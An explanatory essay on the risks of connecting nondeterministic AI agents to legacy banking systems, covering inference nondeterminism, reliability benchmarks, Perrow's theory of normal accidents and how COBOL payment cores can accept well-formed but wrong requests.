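# Connecting AI agents to legacy software: unpredictable components, old systems and shared platforms

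## The argument and the systems it concerns

An AI agent is a large language model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Banks and other companies now connect agents to legacy systems, which are software still in use but built on assumptions that predate its present uses and are only partly documented. Programmers wrote much of this software to handle requests from people and programs that behave predictably. Critics argue that an unpredictable agent and an old system can fail together in ways that neither would alone, and that such failures spread further when many organisations depend on the same platform.

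BNY, a New York bank founded in 1784, uses an agent to repair cross-border payments. Its staff used to correct thousands of missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing fields by hand each day. According to Microsoft, which supplies the bank with cloud computing, the agent reads the address on a payment and must determine, for instance, whether "York" means a place in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It queries a mapping service, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a human reviewer. Validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds.

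The query to the mapping service is a tool call, a structured request from an agent to other software. The system is an agent because it makes such calls in a loop, with a model deciding on the next steps in each iteration (*Towards an Agent Operating System*, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes a model that runs in a loop from one that only answers a prompt. The systems behind BNY's agent are a mixture of mainframes and web screens. The bank had earlier tried bots that followed a fixed script through every screen, but maintaining the scripts left staff "effectively doing two jobs instead of one", according to one manager.

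BNY's in-house AI platform runs partly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which 95% of Fortune 500 companies also use, according to FedScoop's *The self-inflicted wounds of tech monoculture*. A monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same platform, model or component. It affects the blast radius of a failure, meaning everything the failure can damage or interrupt, directly or through dependencies. If BNY's agent misreads addresses, the errors affect BNY's payments, whereas a fault in Azure could reach thousands of companies that have never dealt with BNY.

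A program is deterministic if the same starting state and input always produce the same output and next state. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, express this as a function, in simplified form s′ = f(s, x), where the present state s and the input x determine the next state s′. Nondeterminism is the possibility of different outputs or actions from the same recorded state and input. It is different from error. An agent might look up "York" by postcode on one run and by full address on the next, and arrive at the United Kingdom both times. Mandl and colleagues therefore ask which differences survive into later processing, and above all which ones reach the authoritative state, the recorded data that an organisation treats as true. If a run ended in South Africa and the reviewer let it through, the difference would reach that state.

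### Reading, acting and changing the code

Companies join agents to old software in three ways, and the argument bears on them unequally.

Some agents only read data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, has connectors that fetch a company's business data while keeping each user's existing permissions. Another agent, at BNY, pulls records from several systems to answer a client's question about a late transfer, then queues its draft for a manager. If such an agent misreads the data, the error does no damage until somebody relies on it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats interpreting markets as a plausible task for agents, but calls deterministic services essential for trade execution, portfolio accounting and record updates.

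An agent may also act through the running system, and so change authoritative state. Some vendors build interfaces for this. Sajit Vijayakumar, who heads the banking-software company Infosys Finacle, told Dhruvaraj, in *AI agents will make traditional core banking and batch-based payment systems obsolete*, that Finacle exposes its core banking and payment functions as tools that an agent can find and call. Where no such interface exists, an agent can operate the system through its old screens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes models that read a decades-old terminal as an employee does and adjust when the display changes. This is attractive because replacing a bank's core system can take five years and hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the same article, however, the best AI in September 2026 completed fewer than a third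 of long, realistic screen tasks.

Banks are adding agents anyway, but with limits on what they can do. PYMNTS's *Banks Add AI Agents, Keep Their 40-Year-Old Cores* reports that two technology firms, Sutherland and FlowX.AI, will run more than 220 prebuilt agents on top of existing core systems. Rishi Choudhary, chief executive of the agent company Kastle, calls agents an "action layer" over the core and gives the example of a collections agent that can process a payment but cannot reverse it. That restriction limits the damage the agent can do, but also prevents it from undoing its own mistakes.

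An agent may also change the code itself. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compares two ways of organising a translation out of COBOL, a business programming language still common in banks. The model's output can vary during translation, before the new program runs, so engineers can test the result before anyone depends on it. The harder problem is that real COBOL systems often depend on job scripts, transaction managers and data stores outside the program, so a translation can be correct line by line and still fail to work with one of them.

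The argument is strongest against agents that act. BNY's payment agent stops just short of that, because a person approves what it submits.

### Four premises

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent's action on a given task is not fixed.
2. Legacy software relies on unstated assumptions about its callers.
3. Joining them therefore creates failures that neither has alone.
4. A monoculture enlarges the blast radius of those failures.

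Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, made a similar argument in the Hindustan Times after the outages of November 2026. However, International Business Times UK reported that Microsoft said its own outage that month had nothing to do with AI agents.

Few people dispute that what premise 1 describes can happen. *Recursive Governance* (2026), on risk management for agents in banks, notes that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different sequences of actions, and that these actions include writing to databases and executing trades. Measurement is needed to establish how often the differences matter.

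Premise 2 is hard to check in advance because it concerns assumptions that nobody wrote down. One may be as small as expecting whoever opens a form to first clear a field the program has already filled in.

Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2, despite its "therefore", because both could be true while every variation in the agent's behaviour stayed within what the old software tolerates. Premise 3 needs its own evidence, ideally cases in which the agent did something defensible, the old system did exactly what its programmers specified, and the result was still wrong. There is reason to expect such cases, since *The Headless Firm* (2026) observes that stochastic behaviour shifts failure from a "wrong response code" to a "wrong outcome". For example, old software usually rejects a country code that does not exist, but a valid code for the wrong country would pass the same check.

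*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) provides some direct evidence from failures in one agent system in daily use. The system's developers had 4,286 tests covering its components, but the incidents arose from interactions between components, in combinations no one had thought to test. The system had one human operator, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about how common such failures are elsewhere. Because the system is new, the study supports the idea that failures arise between components but doesn't show that age makes them worse.

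Premise 4 differs from the others because a monoculture widens the damage from any fault, whether or not an agent is involved. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took down 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, and it involved no agent in the argument's sense. Premise 4 adds something about agents only if the agents' own errors are shared across organisations. *The CASE Framework* (2026) lists this among the known risks of large deployments: agents that look independent can fail together because they run on the same base model.

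### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The theory behind premise 3 comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The book separates two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned and unfamiliar ways. Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part affects another. HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes the book's definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items".

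Perrow's examples show why tight coupling and complexity are less dangerous separately than together. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple. When part of it fails, the rest may follow, and people may be unable to stop it, but they understand what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts interact in unexpected ways, but someone can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision. Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. Four failures coincided there, three of which had happened before, and the operators would have handled any one of the four easily on its own. Together, the failures misled the operators, whose trained response made things worse.

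A payment system can also be both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow includes banking among such systems. Suppose the country code that BNY's agent corrects is also used by sanctions screening and tax reporting programs, which different teams wrote decades apart. This interactive complexity means that a reasonable correction in one place could cause trouble in another. Whether the trouble becomes a loss depends on how tightly the system is coupled. The reviewer's queue provides slack. If the bank removed the reviewer and sent corrected payments straight to settlement, the system would be just as complex, but there would be much less time to notice an unexpected effect.

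The argument about agents needs both complexity, which explains why testing the agent and the core separately may miss a failure, and coupling, which explains why staff may not catch that failure in time. In Perrow's scheme, a shared platform counts first as complexity, because he lists "common-mode connections", where one component serves several others, among the marks of a complex system. How fast a fault in the platform causes losses elsewhere also depends on coupling, and Perrow later softened his position on that. After a great deal of repair work, computers still failed at the turn of the year 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

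Perrow also held that accidents in such systems are inevitable, partly because safeguards add complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two properties but reject his pessimism. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooked designs that simplify a system, decouple its parts or add interlocks. Their criticism looks right, but it doesn't undermine the four premises, none of which depends on accidents being inevitable. They also point out that an accident can happen when every component works but the components interact unsafely, a possibility that Perrow's focus on failures leaves out. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* extends this idea to millions of agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to", though the disaster it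 opens with is fictional.

### People are unpredictable callers too

The main objection to the argument is that old software has never had predictable callers. People mistype, skip steps and misread screens, and banks have coped with these mistakes for decades.

A 2024 error at Citigroup shows how badly this can go and how a bank recovers. Four payments totalling $280, bound for a customer's account in Brazil, got stuck in the bank's system after a sanctions check. Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (2025) reports that the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee did not, and the bank credited the customer with $81 trillion. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, missed the error.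 A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, according to Fortune (2025), and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup. The bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, ThinkAdvisor (2025) noted.

This case illustrates premise 2 without involving AI. The system relied on an unstated assumption about its caller, which held until someone unfamiliar with the screen used it. The case is also good evidence for the objection, because the bank absorbed the error. It could do so because it had time, the entry was reversible, and someone was looking at different evidence from the person who made the mistake. Whether agents are a new problem depends on how far they weaken those conditions.

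An agent can repeat a mistake far more often than a person can in the same time. In 90 minutes, a person taking five or six minutes over each payment could repeat a mistake 15 to 18 times. An agent taking 30 seconds could repeat it 180 times, and a bank can run many copies at once. Software already magnifies human mistakes. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and created an order for $444 billion. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader could cancel. In its notice, quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*, the regulator criticised the firm for having no hard block on the whole order and for using a pop-up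 alert that the trader could override without reading it all.

Speed alone is an old problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members questioned whether AI-driven markets pose any risk that algorithmic trading does not, though they noted that AI brings nondeterminism and effects of scale. The new element seems to be that an agent is both variable and fast. In the 2022 case, the variable part was a person, who made one slip, and the fast part was an algorithm that worked as designed.

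Shared error is harder to judge. If three checkers each miss one error in ten, and miss them independently, all three will miss the same error about once in a thousand times. If the checkers are three copies of one model with a single blind spot, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Real people are not fully independent either, as the two Citigroup employees showed. Premise 1 is also in slight tension with premise 4 here, because random variation between runs makes it less likely that every copy errs on the same payment. Agents on the same model would fail together when they share a bias, such as a tendency to read "York" as the English city, but much less often when their errors are random.

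Firms can keep a person in the loop, as BNY does, but Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech given as a senior Bank of England official, said that relying on a human for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic. Requiring reviewers to approve every payment also limits the speed that makes an agent worth having, so the pressure to remove them will grow with the number of payments. In April 2026 the Bank of England reported that firms were not yet using agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly".

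## Why an agent may act differently on the same task

BNY's agent may look up "York" by postcode on one run and by full address on another because of how its language model generates text. The model takes the text so far as input and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

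### From a score to a changed record

To pick a token, the software first turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, "postcode" with a score of 2 and "address" with a score of 1. At T = 1, "postcode" has a probability of 73%, and at T = 0.5 it has 88%. As T approaches 0 the figure approaches 100%, so engineers use "temperature 0" to mean always taking the token with the highest score.

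At higher temperatures, the software uses a random number to choose each token. This randomness is deliberate, and an operator can make it repeatable by fixing the seed used to generate the random numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the seed to the individual request, so the request gets the same random numbers whatever else the server is doing.

A model acts by generating tokens that spell out a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the reply to the text, and the model continues. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as a chain C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂ and so on, where C₁ is the opening instructions, each G is text from the model and each R is a reply from the environment. Every link affects the scores of all the tokens after it. An agent that searched by postcode gets a different reply from one that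 searched by address, so the two runs have different inputs from then on. If the call writes to a database, it also changes the environment, so a second attempt starts from a different state.

### Why temperature 0 does not ensure repeatability

At temperature 0, a model makes no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

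The cause is rounding. A model's scores come from very long sums, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add a = 10.0, b = 0.04, c = 0.04 and d = −0.30.

- From left to right, 10.0 + 0.04 rounds to 10.0, and adding the second 0.04 again gives 10.0. Subtracting 0.30 leaves 9.70.
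- In pairs, a + b rounds to 10.0 and c + d is −0.26. The total is 9.74.

The exact answer is 9.78. If this sum is one token's score and another token scores 9.72, the other token scores higher only under the first order.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch because this makes much better use of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Zhao and colleagues describe a simplified case with two processing units. A request that arrives alone would leave one unit idle, so the software splits the request's sum into pairs, (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, both units are busy, and the software adds each request's numbers from left to right. In the example above, the request would score 9.74 if processed alone and 9.70 if processed in the batch of four.

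The most likely tokens have similar probabilities often enough for this to matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two temperature-0 runs at the token where they diverge. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

He found that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time. He concluded that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, with the sum depending on which finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, but a bank cannot record what other customers were asking at the time, so the outputs are nondeterministic given what the bank knows.

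Outputs can also vary without batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single request alone on an Nvidia H100 and got different outputs. At the 280th step, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, and two tokens swapped places. They traced the variation to one default software component, and disabling it removed the variation.

The hardware a model runs on can also change its answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In the common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, or a little under three of the contest's 30 problems. The variation disappeared in the more precise 32-bit format, but using it doubles memory use and running time.

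Tokens rarely change, but when one does, the text after it usually changes too. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a small Llama model with and without batching. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched immediately after it. Qi and colleagues tested function calls by changing only the other requests in the batch, and 2 of 188 calls came out differently. Two cases are too few for a precise rate, but if each call independently had about a 1% chance of changing, about a fifth of 20-call runs would contain at least one changed call.

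### What repeatable inference costs

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by doing every sum in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software runs slower, however, because it can no longer adapt its calculations to the size of the batch. In a test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on ordinary workloads. The loss could be larger when only some requests needed repeatable answers. With one such request out of eleven, all eleven had to use the slower method, and total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Zhao and colleagues, who tested much larger models, recorded losses of up to 74%.

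Newer methods slow generation less. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and discards everything after the first mismatch. In the test with eleven requests, it ran at 911 tokens a second, compared with the original 931. CoRun pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the fixed-order method, but it wastes computation when few requests are running. BlockLock keeps the shape of the calculation constant for the requests that need protection. It added 5% to 7% to running time, while the fixed-order method more than doubled it. Qi and colleagues tested BlockLock only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those Zhao and colleagues used.

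So cost is becoming a weak reason for not offering repeatable inference. But the guarantees are narrow. CoRun's guarantee holds only while the model, settings, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs all stay the same, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that LLM-42 also works only within one GPU architecture. A bank that rents a model over the internet controls none of these conditions and depends on what the vendor offers. Repeatable inference also doesn't keep the agent's environment the same. If the mapping service adds a new entry for "York", the agent will read a different reply.

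### How much whole runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of these differences over complete tasks. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with automated tests for checking each repair. Three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) attempted every task ten times for each combination of two agent frameworks and two temperature settings, a total of 60,000 runs.

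Each configuration produced ten overall scores, and the best and worst differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in one framework. In the other framework, temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Runs diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview in that framework, the median first difference came at the 5th token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with one to "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the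 fault.

An average score hides this kind of difference, so researchers report two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark then averages over its tasks. Take an agent that succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, and let k be 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts. Only one of them consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 of them all three attempts succeeded, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. The same agent looks almost perfect to a user who can try three times and keep the best result, and poor to one who needs three correct results in a row. With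 k = 1, both measures equal the plain success rate, pass@1.

In the framework its developers had used to train it, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run on average (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Fewer than half of the successes in a typical run were on tasks the agent solved all five times. But chance does not explain most of the failures. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would be about 0.5% and pass@5 about 88%. The real figures are much closer together, so there must be many tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

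### Current models and business tasks

The three models in that study were well behind the frontier of late 2026, and programming is not banking. Newer results cover both gaps to some extent. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs per task on financial auditing problems:

| Model | Success in one run | Success in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% |
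| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on every run for 44% of the tasks and at least once on 87%, so its results varied between runs on 43%. It failed every run on the remaining 13%. The last two rows show that models with similar single-run scores can differ in consistency. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are almost level on one run, but most of Gemini's successes were on tasks it could repeat, which was not true of Kimi's.

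*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) is closer to the work agents do in old systems, because its 507 tasks are business workflows in which actions change stored data. In 20 attempts at each task, Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but every time on only 18%. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, succeeding every time on 48%. GPT-6 Astra was second on consistency, with 47%, although it ranked fifth on average success rate.

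A model's consistency seems to vary with the kind of task. GPT-6 Astra was much less consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 on the auditing tasks, but in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, it earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks, 47 compared with 36. A steady overall score can also hide changes in the results of individual tasks. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total from run to run but the least stable results on each task, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Such variation matters to a bank customer, who needs a particular payment to be handled correctly.

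Unlike the benchmarks above, *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) covers an agent already in use, which answers questions about a company's products by searching its documentation. The agent was given 739 questions ten times each, with the model, tools, documents and settings held fixed. It found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. When two runs gave different answers, they most often first differed in the search. In a fifth of such cases, the first difference was in how many searches the agent launched at the start.

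The study also indicates how much variation is harmless. Ten runs of each question make 45 pairs of answers, or 33,255 pairs across all the questions. An AI judge found that 8,092 pairs, about a quarter, differed in content. The rest gave the same answer, often in different words. In 185 pairs, the answers contradicted each other on matters of fact even though both runs had followed the same search steps.

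### Variation, error, wording and updates

People often call an agent "unpredictable" when they mean one of four things. Mandl and colleagues' function for a deterministic step, s′ = f(s, x), helps to separate them.

Random variation is nondeterminism proper, where s and x do not fix the result, and repeated runs reveal it.

A systematic error is a fault in f itself, and it can recur on every run. If a model always reads "York" as the English city, it will send every payment for York in Western Australia to the wrong country, whatever the temperature or batch. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, also recorded consistent failures: GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type on all three attempts, although it solved more than half the tasks of another type at least once. Running such an agent twice and comparing the answers would not catch the error, because the answers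 would agree.

Making inference deterministic would turn some random variation into systematic error. If DeepSWE-preview were fully repeatable with the same average, it would solve the same 34.4% of tasks every time and always fail the rest. Pass^5 would rise from 15.5% to 34.4%, but pass@5 would fall from 52.9% to 34.4%, because retrying would no longer help. A bank may still prefer this, because an error that appears in one run out of ten is hard even to reproduce, while staff can investigate one that recurs on demand and write a rule to prevent it.

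Sensitivity to wording concerns the input, x. Two inputs may mean the same to a person and still produce different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to spacing, punctuation or letter case shifted performance substantially. A deterministic model can have this weakness too, because "York, WA" and "YORK WA" are different inputs. An agent that repairs malformed addresses is likely to face this problem, because the addresses arrive in many forms. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing consistency across equivalent inputs separately from success across repeated runs, and keeping the two scores separate.

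When a vendor updates a model, it replaces f. The new version may be better on average and still behave differently on cases that a bank has tested and relies on. In the auditing benchmark, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would leave the single-run score at 44% but lower the share of tasks done correctly all eight times from 18% to 13%. Mandl and colleagues recommend recording the model version, prompt, settings and tool permissions before each run. With that record, staff can identify an update as a change of program and repeat their tests. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the effect looks like random variation.

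Premise 1, that an agent's action on a given task is not fixed, is therefore true of agents as companies normally run them. But the variation comes more from present engineering and prices than from language models themselves, and vendors could remove much of it at a moderate cost. It is also less damaging than it sounds, because many different paths lead to equally good results, and later processing may depend only on properties that those results share. A bank should worry more about the many tasks on which even the best models are right on some runs and wrong on others.

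A deterministic program that passes a test will pass it again under the same conditions, so one success is enough. A single test is less reliable for an agent whose behavior varies. An agent that handles a certain kind of payment correctly 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing one test, after which it would get about 30% of those payments wrong. Even with a 99% success rate, an agent has only a 37% chance of handling 100 such payments without an error, if the errors are independent.

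## How a COBOL banking core works and what it assumes about its callers

The harm a wrong request can do depends on the software that receives it. At many large banks, that software is a banking core, which holds the accounts and posts transactions to them. Programmers wrote many of these cores decades ago for mainframes, which are large central computers built for high volumes of transactions. They used COBOL, a language designed in 1959 whose statements resemble English. For example, SUBTRACT PAY-AMOUNT FROM BALANCE takes a payment out of an account.

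### One payment from entry to reconciliation

Suppose a bank clerk sends $1,500.00 from a customer's account to a supplier. The clerk fills in a form on a screen, and the entries go to a transaction monitor, such as IBM's CICS. The monitor starts the right program for each request and keeps simultaneous requests from interfering with each other. It also ensures that a transaction's updates either all take effect or none do.

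The payment program receives the clerk's entries as a record. A COBOL program describes a record field by field:

```
01  PAYMENT-RECORD.
    05  FROM-ACCOUNT   PIC 9(10).
    05  TO-ACCOUNT     PIC 9(10).
    05  PAY-AMOUNT     PIC 9(7)V99.
    05  REASON-CODE    PIC 99.
```

PIC is short for "picture" and gives the shape of a field. Each 9 stands for one digit, and 9(10) means ten digits. The record is fixed-width, so every field always takes up the same number of characters, with no labels or separators. The clerk's payment might look like this:

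```
0012345678008765432100015000007
```

The program reads the first ten characters as the customer's account, the next ten as the supplier's, the next nine as the amount and the last two as a code for the reason. The format is compact and quick to process, but nothing in the record explains the layout, so the sender must already know it.

Next, the program validates the request, checking, for example, that the fields contain digits, that both accounts exist and that the customer has enough money. Many cores then make a provisional entry, which lowers the customer's available balance, and leave the final posting until night.

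The night's work consists of batch jobs, programs that process a whole file of records with nobody at a screen. An IBM guide to modernising batch work lists settlement, ledger postings and reconciliations among their tasks. IBM's *Mainframes working after hours* describes runs of hundreds or thousands of jobs in a set sequence, with backups before and after. The order matters because each job may need the results of earlier ones. For instance, a job that calculates interest needs balances that already include the day's payments.

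Banks traditionally ran these jobs in a batch window, a period with no online transactions. Customers now expect to use their accounts at night. Banks and other businesses therefore rely less on such windows and must design batch jobs to run alongside online work, according to O'Reilly's *Create agile batch by optimizing DB2 access*.

Reconciliation compares records that should agree. An account's opening balance, plus credits and minus debits, should equal its closing balance. Omlex's *T7.3.2*, a guide to processing controls, also recommends checking each opening balance against the previous closing balance. If the figures disagree, the discrepancy goes into an exception report for staff to investigate.

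### A well-formed request for the wrong amount

The V in PIC 9(7)V99 shows where the decimal point belongs. It takes up no character position, according to IBM's *Symbols used in the PICTURE clause*, so the field holds nine digits and the program treats the last two as cents. The amount $1,500.00 is therefore stored as 000150000. This can confuse programmers too. In *Decimal Point*, a mainframe forum thread, abracadabra (2004) asked how PIC 99V99 differs from PIC 99.99 when a program reads a file. Another member replied that 44.44 should appear in the file as 4444 for PIC 99V99 and as 44.44 for PIC 99.99.

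Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for $1,500. The amount field needs nine digits, so the agent pads 1500 with leading zeros. The result, 000001500, is a well-formed request for $15.00. An agent could also request too much by converting dollars to cents twice, which gives 015000000, or $150,000.00.

The table shows how common checks would treat the two mistakes, assuming the bank limits such payments to $10,000.

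| Check | $15.00 sent | $150,000.00 sent |
|---|---|---|
| Nine characters, all digits | Passes | Passes |
| Amount greater than zero | Passes | Passes |
| Limit of $10,000 | Passes | Caught |
| Enough money in the account | Passes | Caught if the balance is too low |
| Check digit in the account number | Passes | Passes |
| Debits equal credits | Passes | Passes |
| Batch total added up from the records sent | Passes | Passes |
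| Batch total added up from the invoices | Caught | Caught |

Auditors know about this kind of error. *Systems Development, Program Changes, and Application Controls* (2015) explains that range checks exist to catch shifted decimal points, and gives the example of a firm that accepts only hourly pay rates between $8 and $20. A shift of two places changes a value by a factor of 100, so a range check will always catch it if the top of the range is less than 100 times the bottom. In the pay example, the top is only 2.5 times the bottom. But legitimate payments can run from a few cents to millions of dollars, and a single range that wide will catch few shifts.

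Reconciliation does not detect the error because all the later records derive from the same wrong amount. The customer's balance falls by $15.00, the supplier's bank receives $15.00 and every ledger balances. A total calculated directly from the invoices would show the $1,485.00 shortfall. Without that check, the first sign of the error may be a complaint from the supplier.

An amount that is too small may also get less scrutiny. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Ryt Bank in Malaysia, whose customers make payments by chatting with an AI. Malaysian rules require a second form of authentication, such as a fingerprint, when a transfer between individuals or the day's total exceeds 250 ringgit. A 1,500 ringgit transfer misread as 15 ringgit would usually need only a single confirmation.

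A confirmation step can catch the error if it shows the amount the core will post. If it shows the agent's record of the invoice instead, the customer will approve $1,500.00 and the core will move $15.00.

### How far strict formats protect the core

Strict formats protect the core from an unpredictable caller when its requests are malformed. If the agent had sent 0001500.00, which has ten characters, the program would have read the first nine, found a decimal point among them and rejected the record.

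Ryt Bank's results offer some support for the reply. Chua and colleagues report that fewer than 1.5% of cases in the bank's logs contained hallucinations (content the model had made up), mostly in answers to general questions. They say the rare cases in payments did not affect execution, because of strict validation, a model that screens requests and a compulsory confirmation by the customer. However, the validator checks things like whether the bank's name is valid and whether the amount is above zero, so a transfer of 15.00 would pass. The bank tolerates a hallucination rate of up to 0.5% in high-stakes tasks such as transfers. With about 80,000 transactions a month, that would allow up to 400 faulty requests, and the customer would have to notice any that were well-formed.

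Strict validation may even help produce the error. An agent told that "amount must be nine digits" will try to correct its request, and adding zeros to 1500 satisfies the rule. A fixed program would have stopped at the first rejection and left a person to find out why. This example is constructed, but it is the type of failure that premise 3 requires, because neither the agent's correction nor the core's response is unreasonable.

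A field can also accept values beyond its declared limits. IBM's *Formats for numeric data* explains that one binary version of a PIC S99V99 field accepts values up to 327.67, although the declaration appears to limit it to 99.99. An agent that learned the limits from the declaration would be wrong about what the program accepts.

A human programmer could also misplace the decimal point, but a programmer writes and tests the conversion only once. Agents commonly connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and calling tools. According to slides from IBM (2026), a programmer using an ordinary interface must know the exact type and format of every input, whereas with MCP the model supplies the inputs from context. An agent may therefore fill in the field correctly in testing and incorrectly a week later.

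This error is easy to prevent. Middleware, the software that connects newer programs to the core, can accept 1500.00 as an ordinary decimal number and convert it to the nine digits, so the agent never handles the old format. A bank can do this for every field whose format it understands, so the harder problems are in what the format doesn't express.

### What programmers left unwritten

The core's programmers could leave out some checks because trained staff made them. A clerk who types 1500 and sees 15.00 on the next screen will probably stop. An agent might also notice the error if it has the invoice and the core returns the amount in a readable form. But if the reply is only "accepted", or repeats 000001500, the agent has nothing new to compare with the invoice. The core may also not detect that the caller has changed. Maloy (2025) explains in *Demystifying IBM CICS Transaction Server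 agents for Z* that IBM's agents link each user's email address to that person's mainframe identity and obtain a single-use pass for the request. This makes good use of existing security, but software that checks only the identity will treat the agent as the employee.

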